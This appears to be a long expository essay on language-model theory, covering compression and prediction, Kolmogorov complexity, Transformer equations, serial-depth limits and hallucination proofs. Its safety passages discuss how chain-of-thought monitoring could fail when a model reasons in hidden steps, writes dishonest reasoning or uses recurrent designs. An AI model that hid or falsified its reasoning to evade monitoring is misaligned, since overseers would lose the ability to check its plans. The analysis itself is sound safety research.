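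Gzip saves space by replacing a repeated string with a reference to an earlier copy. A continuation can therefore compress well as a whole even if its first byte doesn't, and a method that tests one byte at a time will miss it. Gzip also writes its output in whole bytes, so most candidates lead to files of the same length, and any candidate that needs one more byte becomes 256 times less probable. Small errors then build up, because each wrong pixel becomes part of the context for predicting the next pixel.

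A better compressor would still have a rounding problem. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, give the example of a source that produces 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. Code lengths are whole numbers, so the recipe's weights are always powers of two, and the closest probabilities it can produce are 2/3 and 1/3. This error adds about 0.014 bits per token, or about 14 bits over a thousand tokens.

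Mazor and colleagues avoid this loss by working with whole texts. They prove an equivalence for compressors they call monotone, meaning that if one text comes before another alphabetically, its code must come first too. Arithmetic coding is monotone because it lays out the intervals alphabetically, so every text that starts with "dawn" gets a smaller number than any text that starts with "noon".

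Let $\delta$ be the number of bits per text, on average, by which a predictor or compressor exceeds the entropy. The theorem has two halves:

- From an efficient predictor with an excess of $\delta$, one can build an efficient order-preserving compressor with an excess of at most $\delta + 2$.
- From an efficient order-preserving compressor with an excess of $\delta$, one can build an efficient predictor with an excess of at most $\delta$.

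The proof that a predictor can be turned into a compressor uses arithmetic coding and checks that it runs in reasonable time. The sender must find where a text's interval begins, which is the total probability of all texts that sort before it. There are far too many of these to list, but they can be grouped by the first token where they differ from the text. In the example, those that differ at the first token contribute 3/8, those that differ at the second contribute nothing, and those that differ at the third contribute 1/4 of 1/8. The sum is 26/64, and calculating it takes only one set of next-token probabilities per position.

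The proof from compressor to predictor starts by decoding random bits. Suppose the receiver flips a coin repeatedly and decodes the results as if they were a message. The flips begin with 011010 one time in 64, so a text with that codeword appears at least one time in 64. In general, a text with a code of length $\ell$ appears with a probability of at least $2^{-\ell}$, so its log loss is no more than $\ell$. (Some sequences of flips may contain no valid codeword. The proof assigns these to the nearest earlier text, which can only raise probabilities.)

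This method produces whole texts, but a predictor needs the probability of each next token. The probability of "noon" after "The ferry leaves at" is the number of coin-flip sequences that lead to texts beginning "The ferry leaves at noon", divided by the number that lead to texts beginning "The ferry leaves at". With a thousand flips there are $2^{1000}$ sequences, too many to count one by one. But texts with the same beginning are next to each other in alphabetical order, like the words in a dictionary that start with "fer", and an order-preserving code keeps their sequences together in a single run. The predictor can therefore find the two ends of each run by binary search, which halves the range at each step and so takes about a thousand steps per end. Subtracting the positions of the ends gives the size of the run.

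Feeding random bits to an arithmetic decoder also connects the compression and navigation views, because it is equivalent to sampling from the language model at temperature 1. The decoder recovers a particular text exactly when given that text's code, but random bits produce a plausible text that may never have existed. Both cases use the same model, so its ability to reproduce a true document from a short code is no reason to expect the documents it generates to be true.

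### When a good compressor gives a bad predictor

Without the order requirement, the equivalence probably fails. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, since nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would settle whether P equals NP. But most cryptographers believe they exist, and modern cryptography relies on them.

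If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which are programs that stretch a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell apart from coin flips. Mazor and colleagues imagine a collection of files that each contain a generator's output followed by its seed. Suppose the output is 2,000 bits long and the seed is 1,000. A compressor can keep only the seed, because the receiver can run the generator again to recover the output. It therefore needs 1,000 bits per file, which is exactly the entropy.

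A next-token predictor has to begin with the output, which looks like coin flips, so it can't do much better than a probability of 1/2 for each bit and uses about 2,000 bits before it reaches the seed. If it did much better, its probabilities would give an efficient test for telling the generator's output from real coin flips, which contradicts the assumption that no such test exists. Strictly, the proof applies to sufficiently long seeds. The excess grows in proportion to the length of the file, so no fixed allowance like the 2 bits in the theorem can cover it.

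The files contain no information that the predictor lacks in principle, since with unlimited time it could try every seed. If the files put the seed first, a predictor could use 1,000 bits to encode the seed, run the generator, and give every later bit a probability of 1. The files are hard to predict because the output comes before the seed that produced it. Ordinary prose has little of this difficulty, although a page that prints the answer before the working has a mild form of it.

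Mazor and colleagues also show that the order requirement is unnecessary if no one-way functions exist, even in a slightly weaker form, because any efficient compressor would then yield a predictor about as good, with a small extra error. So the requirement is necessary if and only if this kind of cryptography is possible.

They suggest that the order requirement explains why predictors built from compressors have done badly in practice. The requirement does explain why no method of building a predictor could work for every compressor. But whole-byte output and weak compression are probably enough to explain gzip's poor results, and photographs don't contain hidden cryptographic seeds. The theorem also puts no limit on $\delta$, so it guarantees only that a language model compresses about as well as it predicts, whether it predicts well or badly.

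### Shortest programs and generalisation

The equivalence concerns text from a single source. It doesn't explain why a model that learned from web pages can answer a question nobody has asked before. A more ambitious argument is that compression explains this too.

Ted Chiang explains the basic idea clearly in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, although he doubts it applies to ChatGPT. Any compressor could shrink a file of a million worked examples of arithmetic, but the smallest version would probably be a calculator program that regenerates them. The calculator would also solve problems that aren't in the file. This is part of the reasoning behind the Hutter Prize, which since 2006 has paid people to compress a sample of Wikipedia into less and less space, in the hope that doing so will require understanding it.

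Kolmogorov complexity makes this idea precise. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. A million digits of π have a low complexity because a short program can calculate them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. Changing the programming language changes the value by at most a constant, because a program in one language can include a translator for another.

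No compressor can beat $K(x)$, the length of the shortest program that prints $x$, by more than a constant. A compressed file together with its decompression program is itself a program that prints $x$, so the shortest program can't be longer than the two combined. But no algorithm can calculate $K(x)$ for every string.

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff turned the same idea into a method of prediction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which the probability of a string of bits $x$ is

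$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum covers every program $p$ that makes a universal computer $U$ print something beginning with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the program's length in bits. The probability that the next bit is 0 equals $M(x0)/M(x)$, where $x0$ is $x$ followed by a 0.

For example, suppose that only two programs can produce the string 010101. One has 10 bits and repeats "01" forever, and the other has 20 bits and prints "010101" and then only 1s. The shorter program has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as much weight, so the next bit is 0 with a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. If the next bit is 1, the shorter program drops out of the sum and only the longer one remains.

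Suppose a program $q$ of length $\ell(q)$ predicts a text well. Because the mixture includes $q$, the total log loss of Solomonoff's method can exceed that of $q$ by at most $\ell(q)$ bits, plus a constant that depends on the choice of computer. If the rule behind a text fits into 1,000 bits, then not knowing the rule in advance adds at most 1,000 bits (plus the constant) to the total loss, even over a trillion tokens. No algorithm can run the method exactly, just as none can find the shortest program in general, but computers can approximate the mixture's probabilities from below.

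Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied these ideas to neural networks in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. He wanted to explain why training on one task, such as predicting unlabelled text, should help with another task that people care about. If a huge file of web text and a small file of questions with answers compressed to 900 and 10 megabytes separately, but to 905 megabytes together, the 5 megabytes saved would come from patterns that the files share. A better compressor finds more of these patterns. The best possible compressor, which Sutskever described as having no regret, would miss nothing in the web text that could help with the questions.

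The best possible compressor finds the shortest program that produces the data, which nobody can compute. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*, Sutskever argued that large neural networks approximate this compressor when trained with gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of parameters described in the introduction. A network is a kind of small computer, and its parameters are the program it runs, so on this account training is a search through programs. Larger networks can run more programs and should come closer to the ideal compressor.

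As evidence, Sutskever used iGPT, a 2020 OpenAI experiment in which a network learned to predict the next pixel in images. The better it predicted pixels, the more useful its internal values were for recognising what the images showed. We would expect this if the argument were right, but also if learning to predict pixels happened to require detecting edges and shapes. Sutskever acknowledged a simpler explanation for the behaviour of GPT models, which is that a document with a repeating pattern will probably continue the pattern.

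The main objection is that gradient descent doesn't look for short programs. The total length of a two-part description is

$$\text{length of the model} + \text{length of the text, given the model}$$

and log loss measures only the length of the text. A network large enough to memorise its training text could reduce its log loss almost to zero without finding any rule that works elsewhere. Gradient descent also moves by small steps from a random starting point, so it may never reach a short program that has no gradual path leading to it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) puts the conclusion in its title.

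Chiang's evidence supports the same conclusion. GPT-3, a model from 2020, could usually add or subtract two-digit numbers, but with five digits it was right only about 10% of the time. Its mistakes suggested that it wasn't carrying the 1, even though the web contains many explanations of how to do so. Training hadn't found the short program for arithmetic, so gradient descent can miss a short program. It may not always do so, since later models are much better at arithmetic.

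If a network sees each text only once, memorising a text can't explain a low loss on it, because the loss is measured before the network trains on that text. With online coding, the training program and a code whose length is the sum of these losses completely describe the data. The program is tiny compared with the parameters, and Delétang and colleagues note that counting the program instead of the parameters gives better compression for very large networks. In this precise sense, training finds a fairly short description of its text. But nothing shows that this description is close to the shortest one, and the low losses only demonstrate generalisation to more text of the same kind.

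Researchers could also change what training optimises. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) points out that common measures of a network's description length capture some regularities and miss others. It proves that measures with guarantees like those of Kolmogorov complexity exist for Transformers, the usual architecture of language models. A network that minimised one of these measures would have nearly the shortest description as the network and data grow. The proof doesn't show that gradient descent would reach this minimum, and it doesn't apply to models trained in the ordinary way.

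Sutskever's argument is therefore best read as a hypothesis about why training works as well as it does. It fits the fact that models generalise, but it doesn't predict how far a particular network will generalise or on which tasks it will fail.

### Two meanings of compression

In the theorem, the receiver uses the model and the code together to recover a text exactly. The sender and receiver share the model, like a codebook, but only the code specifies which text was sent. The text need not have been in the model's training data.

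Chiang's comparison is about the weights alone, with no code. He asks us to imagine losing internet access forever and keeping a copy of the web on a server with only 1% of the space it needs. An exact copy won't fit, so a program stores statistical regularities instead, and we get answers that convey the gist. If 99% of the original is gone, we should expect much of the reconstruction to be invented.

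Chiang introduces the comparison with an incident from 2013. Workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan on a Xerox machine. The plan showed three rooms with areas of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but on the copy all three labels read 14.13. To save space, the copier stored similar-looking patches of an image only once, and it had treated the labels as the same. The workers would have noticed a problem if the labels had been blurry, but the incorrect labels were easy to read. He thinks hallucinations are the same kind of error, and that people can detect them only by checking against the original.

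This is why we would expect a lossy copy to give the ferry captain a typical birth year, as described in the introduction. The theorem doesn't imply any such loss. A model can be an excellent lossless compressor even if its weights retain almost nothing of any particular text, because the compressed code supplies whatever the weights lack.

The orange juice comparison from Computational Complexity corrects Chiang on what the loss consists of. Many different articles about the same ferry would be equally good, and the one on Wikipedia is just one of them. The blog post expresses this with the Kolmogorov structure function. An ideal program $p$ describes a set of $m$ articles that includes the real one, $x$, and

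$$|p| + \log_2 m \approx K(x)$$

If the article has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the program takes 4,000, the other 6,000 bits only identify which member of the set somebody happened to write. A generative model can discard those bits and choose another member at random. This process is meant to produce a new article that is just as good, whereas JPEG compression approximates the original picture.

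The correction is right about wording, where another version does no harm. It doesn't remove the problem with facts, because everything depends on which details the program keeps. If it keeps the captain's birth year, every article in the set will have the correct year. If it treats the year as part of the randomness, the articles will have different years, and nearly all of them will be wrong. The post accepts that no algorithm can find the ideal program and that real models will sometimes make mistakes. A reader's comment below it defends Chiang by taking the "original picture" to be the knowledge in the training text rather than its exact words. On that reading, a wrong year is a loss and a new sentence isn't, so the two comparisons mostly agree. (Information theory has a formal account of how much error a given amount of storage forces, called rate-distortion theory, but it needs a measure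 of error that somebody has to choose.)

Chiang also proposed a test for his analogy. Saving a JPEG again and again makes it worse, so he predicted that OpenAI would try to keep ChatGPT's output out of GPT-4's training data. If models produced text good enough to train new models, he wrote, the analogy would no longer apply. Developers now train models on model-generated text, as in the Self-Taught Reasoner method from the introduction. But that method keeps only answers that pass a check, and the check adds information that wasn't in the model. So success with filtered text doesn't show whether the unfiltered output is a degraded copy.

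A separate disagreement concerns what compression would rule out. Chiang argues that a model that rephrases the web creates an illusion of understanding, as a student would by paraphrasing a textbook. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, replies that a compressor can still have representations. Yetman defines a representation as an internal state that carries information about some feature in a form the system can use. The state must also help cause the system to behave reliably where that feature matters, as a map does for a driver. A network has to save space and might well do so by forming such states, so compression could be how representations arise.

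Yetman's strongest evidence that models don't simply memorise comes from testing them on cases left out of their training data. A model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves still made legal moves 99.98% of the time when researchers removed a quarter of the possible games from its training data. A table of memorised games couldn't do that. Yetman doesn't claim that such a model understands anything, and the argument doesn't depend on it.

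This reply shows that "it has no representations" doesn't follow from "it only compresses", an inference that is another case of the Redescription Fallacy. But it doesn't show that any particular model represents captains, ferries or truth. Yetman also treats minimising log loss as if it automatically gave the shortest description, which ignores the length of the model, as Sutskever's critics would point out. Chiang accepts in his own calculator example that good enough compression might require finding real principles. He complained that GPT-3 hadn't found them, and only evidence about a particular model can settle whether the same is true of it.

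### What follows for safety

Almost no safety conclusions follow from the theorem. It relates predictions to text, whatever the text contains, so even Solomonoff's method would repeat the old departure time if it learned from the introduction's hundred outdated web pages. The theorem also doesn't cover what a model does with an email account, or whether post-training has made it honest. A developer can still use an assistant's probabilities for arithmetic coding, but the number of bits only measures how well those probabilities fit the text.

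A low average loss doesn't rule out terrible behaviour in rare situations. Suppose one text in a billion contains a phrase that makes a model produce something dangerous, and that this adds 1,000 bits to its loss on that text. Its average loss rises by a millionth of a bit per text, too little to notice.

The same arithmetic suggests that a good predictor of the web need not be ready to produce everything on it. Suppose 1% of the training texts are of some harmful kind, and a model gives that kind a total probability of one in a million. If its other relative probabilities stay right, this adds only about 0.12 bits per text to the average compressed length. An ordinary web page takes thousands of bits, so a model could avoid the harmful kind almost completely and still be an excellent compressor. Whether training can produce such a model is a separate question, but the theorem is no reason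 to think it can't.

Several familiar safety arguments depend on lossy compression. One is that models will get rare facts wrong more often than common ones. Another is that the weights may contain private or copyrighted text that somebody could extract. A third is that leaving a dangerous document out of the training data will keep its details out of the model. All of these concern what the weights retain, which researchers have to measure.

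Good compression of a document is weak evidence that the model's weights contain it, because a model can also compress a conventional document well without having seen it. A random 128-bit password is a better test. It has no pattern, so a model without access to it should need about 128 bits to encode it. If a model needs only 3 bits and the password is not in its context, its weights almost certainly contain the password.

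## What follows from the network's equations

The compression theorem holds for anything that outputs probabilities, however it calculates them. The network view describes how a language model calculates them. Nobody disputes the equations, which fit on a page, but people draw some doubtful conclusions from them. The most common is that a model is "just matrix multiplication" and so cannot reason or be dangerous.

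### One layer of a Transformer

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, set out the standard equations, and the version here differs only in notation. Take the four tokens of "The ferry leaves at" and call them $w_1$ to $w_4$. The network first turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers:

$$x_i = E(w_i) + P(i)$$

$E(w_i)$ is the list of numbers learned for that token during training, and $P(i)$ is another list that marks its position $i$. The position matters because "the ferry hit the pier" and "the pier hit the ferry" contain the same tokens in a different order.

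The vectors then pass through a stack of $L$ layers. The first half of each layer, attention, moves information between positions. It uses matrices, which are tables of weights. Multiplying a vector by a matrix gives a new vector, each entry of which is a weighted sum of the old entries. Three matrices turn every $x_i$ into a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

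The layer compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, which gives a score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A query or key has $d_k$ entries, and dividing by the square root of $d_k$ stops the scores from growing merely because the vectors are long. A softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the layer uses the shares to mix the values:

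$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad a_i = W_O \sum_{j=1}^{i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share that position $j$ contributes, and the matrix $W_O$ converts the mixture back into $d$ numbers. Suppose the scores at the fourth position, "at", are 0 for "The", 1.39 for "ferry", 0.69 for "leaves" and 0 for "at". The shares are then 1/8, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so the value from "ferry" makes up half the mixture. The same matrices would give different shares in another sentence.

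A layer does this several times in parallel, in $H$ "heads" that each have their own four matrices. It adds all the results to the vector that was already there:

$$y_i = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_i^{(h)}$$

The second half of the layer works on each position separately:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = y_i + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 y_i + b_1) + b_2$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are two more matrices, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are vectors of constants. ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, and it applies to each entry in turn. The next layer takes the new vectors and repeats the whole procedure with its own weights. After the last layer, a final matrix $W_U$ turns the vector at the last position, $x_n^{(L)}$, into the scores from the introduction:

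$$u = W_U\, x_n^{(L)}$$

$W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the score for "noon" comes from multiplying the "noon" row by the last vector. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

Real models also rescale the vectors at several points, a step called normalisation. Kolaitis and Sengupta leave it out, but warn that it can drastically change what a network can compute, depending on how one models it. Many recent models use a smoother function than ReLU. None of the steps involves chance, so apart from rounding differences, the same context gives the same probabilities every time.

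### Why the nonlinear steps matter

Suppose we removed the ReLU and the constants from the second half of a layer. Two matrices in a row do no more than one, because

$$W_2(W_1 x) = (W_2 W_1)\,x$$

and the product $W_2 W_1$ is itself a matrix that anyone could work out in advance. Putting the constants back doesn't help, since $W_2(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$ is still one matrix times $x$ plus one vector. A hundred layers of this kind would collapse into a single layer.

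That single layer would fail at some simple tasks. "It isn't true that the ferry isn't running" means that the ferry is running, because the two negatives cancel. Let $x$ be 1 if the first negative is present and 0 if not, and let $y$ do the same for the second. The sentence means "the ferry isn't running" when exactly one of them is 1, a rule known as exclusive-or. A linear formula $ax + by + c$ can't compute this rule. It must give 0 with no negatives, so $c = 0$, and 1 with either negative alone, so $a = b = 1$. With both negatives, it then gives 2 instead of 0.

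Two ReLUs are enough to solve the problem:

$$f(x, y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$$

| $x$ | $y$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ | $f(x,y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

This is a small version of the two-matrix block, in which both rows of $W_1$ are (1, 1), $b_1$ is (0, −1), $W_2$ is (1, −2) and $b_2$ is 0. Handling a third negative requires a third ReLU, and so on. A classic result about neural networks is that a block of this form, with enough ReLUs, can approximate any continuous function over a limited range. The form of the equations therefore rules out very little, and what a particular network calculates depends on its weights.

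Attention is nonlinear too, because the shares depend on the same vectors they mix. Doubling the input of a linear map doubles its output, but in the attention equations above, doubling every vector quadruples the scores and raises the share of "ferry" from 50% to over 90%.

### A different matrix for every input

A nonlinear network still has an exact linear equivalent, provided that the input stays the same. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, starts from the fact that each nonlinear step in many open models can take the form $A(x) \cdot x$, where the factor $A(x)$ depends on the input. One example is the Swish function in Qwen 3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

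$$\mathrm{Swish}(z) = z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(z), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

At $z = 2$ the sigmoid is 0.88, so Swish outputs 1.76. If we fix the sigmoid factor at 0.88, Swish becomes the linear map $z \mapsto 0.88z$, which is still correct at $z = 2$. At $z = -2$, however, this map gives −1.76, while Swish gives −0.24 because the sigmoid has changed to 0.12.

Golden freezes the attention shares and the divisors in the normalisation steps in the same way. The derivative of the frozen network then gives one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's starting vector by its matrix and adding the results gives the network's final vector. (The ordinary derivative wouldn't work, because it also counts the change in the factors. For example, the slope of Swish at 2 is 1.09, and multiplying that by 2 gives 2.18, but the value of Swish at 2 is 1.76.) Golden reports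 relative errors below $10^{-13}$ on models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families with up to 14 billion parameters, using 64-bit arithmetic. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, gives errors of about $10^{-6}$ with 32-bit numbers and $10^{-3}$ with 16-bit numbers. We would expect this pattern if rounding were the only source of error.

This accuracy is less remarkable than it sounds, because for any nonzero input vector and any output vector, some matrix turns one into the other, just as some number turns 2 into 1.76. Golden's matrices are interesting because they come from the network's own operations, so their structure may show which parts of the input mattered. For example, given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Qwen 3 14B predicts "only", and the strongest components of the matrices in its later layers correspond to words such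 as "bridge", "highway" and "exit".

The matrices can't be used to predict what the model will do in general. Those for "The ferry leaves at" don't apply to "The train leaves at". To get the right ones, Golden has to run the network on the new sentence, which already produces the output. Golden also points out that the matrices are extremely different even a short distance from the original input.

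Yetman describes a similar problem in explaining animals, using an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder under many different conditions. An account of its nerves and muscles would be different each time, whereas the hypothesis that the squirrel has a goal and some internal map of the garden covers every case and predicts new ones. A matrix for each sentence is like the account of nerves and muscles, in that it can be perfectly accurate without showing what the sentences have in common.

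### Does "just matrix multiplication" rule out reasoning?

The phrase is false if taken literally. A model that only multiplied its input by fixed matrices would be equivalent to a single layer and couldn't even handle a double negative. A more careful critic would include the nonlinear functions and argue that a long chain of weighted sums and thresholds can't reason because none of its steps reasons.

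But a whole can do things that its parts can't. In the exclusive-or example, the block can compute exclusive-or even though neither matrix can, nor can a single ReLU applied to a weighted sum. So even the more careful version of the argument commits the Redescription Fallacy from the introduction, but this doesn't prove that language models reason. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* suggests asking whether the operations, suitably organised, carry out the same processes as a mind at a more abstract level. General facts about untrained networks can't answer that question, because a network with random weights does the same kind of calculation and produces gibberish.

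The best form of the argument is about evidence. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) describes critics who accept that a behaviour would normally be evidence of some mental capacity, but argue that the way the model produces it undermines that evidence. The clearest example is reports of feelings, because the training text is full of people describing what they feel, and a model could learn to write such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Similarly, if a logic puzzle and its solution were on the web, a model might give the right answer without reasoning, so the answer is not good evidence of reasoning.

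This is a sound objection to counting familiar puzzles as evidence, but it is weaker against new ones. The network's equations allow both memorised answers and general methods. Finding out which a model is using requires testing it on problems that its training text can't have contained, as in Yetman's Othello example, or looking inside it. So the argument is a reason to be careful about the evidence, and it has little to do with the matrices.

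Critics sometimes make the opposite mistake when models fail. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) discusses researchers who saw models make errors on larger versions of logic puzzles and concluded that the models don't think at all. That conclusion would follow only if reasoning were all or nothing, but people differ in how well they reason.

Matrix multiplication can be dangerous, and the claim that it can't is the weakest part of the argument. A computer virus is also only simple operations on numbers, and it does harm because of what those operations control. A model with access to email or a bank account can do harm for the same reason, as Shanahan and colleagues pointed out about role play. Whether the model reasons matters only because it affects which tokens the model produces.

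### Limits on a single token

Every token passes through the same number of layers, whether it is a full stop or the answer to a difficult sum. This limit appears in the equations but not in the other two views. In Llama 3.1 405B, nearly every parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the network performs roughly 810 billion operations for either token. Attention adds operations as the context grows, but the number of layers stays the same.

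Most of these operations happen in parallel. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead count the longest sequence of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a computer can add two pairs at the same time and then add the totals. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they find that the calculation for one token takes at most 4,490 steps in the smallest version and 11,662 in the largest. In the largest, the bound for a context of $T$ tokens is

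$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

so doubling the context adds only 20 steps. These are upper bounds, and a cleverer arrangement of the same calculation might need fewer.

Some tasks seem to need a sequence of steps that grows with the input. For example, suppose ferries connect six ports, labeled A through F, and the crossings are listed in no particular order: C to F, A to D, E to C, D to B. A passenger who starts at A ends up at B, by way of D, and the natural way to find this is to follow one crossing at a time. With a thousand ports, the passenger might make hundreds of crossings.

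Complexity theorists study such tasks with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, if the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The gates may be AND, OR, NOT or majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) surveys proofs that a Transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can't solve anything outside TC⁰ if it has to answer at once. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves that such a network can't follow one of two chains to its end, as in the ferry example, provided that TC⁰ differs from a larger class called NC¹. NC¹ circuits can get slowly deeper as the input gets longer.

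Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues (2024) with the first limits for multi-layer language models that don't depend on this assumption. *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning* (2026) stresses that the TC⁰ limits also concern what happens as inputs grow without end. They imply that any fixed network must fail on some sufficiently long list of crossings, but that list could have fifty ports or fifty million, so the limits are of little use for predicting where a particular model will fail.

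Failures that seem to come from this limit can have other causes. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* cites results from 2021 for Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, whose success rate fell by a factor of two to three with each extra operation in a chain. A depth limit could produce that pattern, but so could a model that gets each operation wrong more than half the time. Long addition and multiplication are both in TC⁰, so the limit doesn't explain why GPT-3 failed to carry the 1.

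### Written steps and tools

A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps before its answer, which is called chain of thought. For the ferry passenger, it can write "A to D, D to B". Finding each new port takes only one look-up in the list, starting from the port the model has just written. The network runs through all its layers again for every token, so the total number of steps grows with the length of the text.

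The gain depends on how many tokens the network may write. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* reports modest gains if the number of written tokens grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If it grows in proportion to the length, a Transformer can handle every task that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one pass through the input, such as checking whether a long string of negatives cancels out. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) reports that if the number may grow as any fixed power of the length, the network can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in reasonable time.

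These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) describes a proof by Kraus and colleagues that any problem a Transformer can learn from shorter examples and then solve correctly on longer ones is still in TC⁰, even with chain of thought. The proof assumes, among other things, a finite alphabet and a standard way of marking positions. A model could therefore follow ferry routes perfectly at the lengths in its training data and still go wrong on longer ones. How far this applies to real models depends on whether they fit the assumptions.

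Tools remove other restrictions. If a model writes a short program to follow the crossings and another computer runs it, the program can repeat a step a million times without any further computation by the network. Tools can also supply missing facts. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes GeneGPT, which connected Codex to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, whereas models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The databases probably contributed more to that gain than extra steps of calculation did. In either case, a limit proved for one pass through the network doesn't apply to the whole system.

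### Consequences for safety

Within the calculation for one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. It can reach the early layers again only as a token that the program adds to the context. Long sequences of steps therefore have to pass through written text, which people or other programs can check for signs of trouble. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that this makes monitoring more dependable for tasks that need a lot of serial reasoning, and they mention long-term planning as a likely example.

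The argument has gaps. Several thousand steps may be enough for some harmful reasoning that never appears in the text, and nobody knows how much a model can do in that many steps. The text can also mislead, because a model that needs to write its reasoning down may still do so dishonestly or unclearly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that much more training for correct answers could make the written reasoning harder to understand.

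The safeguard also depends on the architecture. In a recurrent network, which passes internal vectors directly from one token to the next, the number of hidden steps grows in proportion to the length of the text. A model that feeds its last vector, instead of a token, back into its first layer can also reason at length without writing anything readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs for this reason. If such designs work better, avoiding them could mean building weaker models, and a single developer would have little reason to do that alone.

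The equations also have no separate place for rules or goals. An ordinary booking program might contain a line that rejects any departure missing from the timetable, and a programmer can find that line, test it and prevent others from changing it. A Transformer has only its matrices and constants. If post-training makes a model refuse to invent departures, it does so by adjusting the same kinds of numbers that produce grammar and spelling. The refusal is a tendency of the whole calculation, so nobody can guarantee it by inspecting one component. A rule that must never fail belongs in a separate program, like Bottou and Schölkopf's verification machine.

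Anyone with the weights can read every number in the calculation. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers and uses vectors of 3,072 numbers, so for four tokens the layer outputs alone contain about 344,000 numbers. A researcher can also change any of them partway through, which makes the interventions mentioned in the introduction possible. Neuroscientists cannot read or change a brain's activity this completely. In one pilot test, Golden mixed a matrix from the phrase "The Golden Gate" into one of Qwen 3 8B's middle layers, and the model then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge.

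The equations specify how to calculate the 500th entry of a vector after layer 20, but not whether that entry has anything to do with ferries, falsehood or both. Researchers have to find that out by experiment, and they have identified directions and circuits (groups of connected parts) that affect what trained models write.

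## Proofs about why models state falsehoods

Researchers have proved results about how often a model will state a falsehood by starting from the training text, the memory available for facts, or the way developers grade answers. Each starting point leads to a different explanation and a different remedy. The proofs mostly leave out the network's equations, which don't determine how often a model states falsehoods.

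### Facts that appear once or never

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. No rule connects these facts, so a model can't infer one it hasn't seen. The other assumptions favor the model. The training text contains no errors, the world doesn't change, and the model generates statements without prompts that could mislead it.

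Their result applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if all the statements to which it gives the same probability, taken together, appear in human text about as often as the model predicts. If it gives a thousand statements one chance in a million each, together they should make up about one thousandth of the text people write. Some of them can be rare or even false, as long as the total is right.

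Now suppose the training text contains ten notes, each giving one ferry captain's year of birth. Six are about the same famous captain, two are about another, and two are about captains who appear only once. If we remove a note at random, there is a 2 in 10 chance that the other nine never mention its captain. So an eleventh note has roughly a 20% chance of being about a captain who is new to the model. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's.

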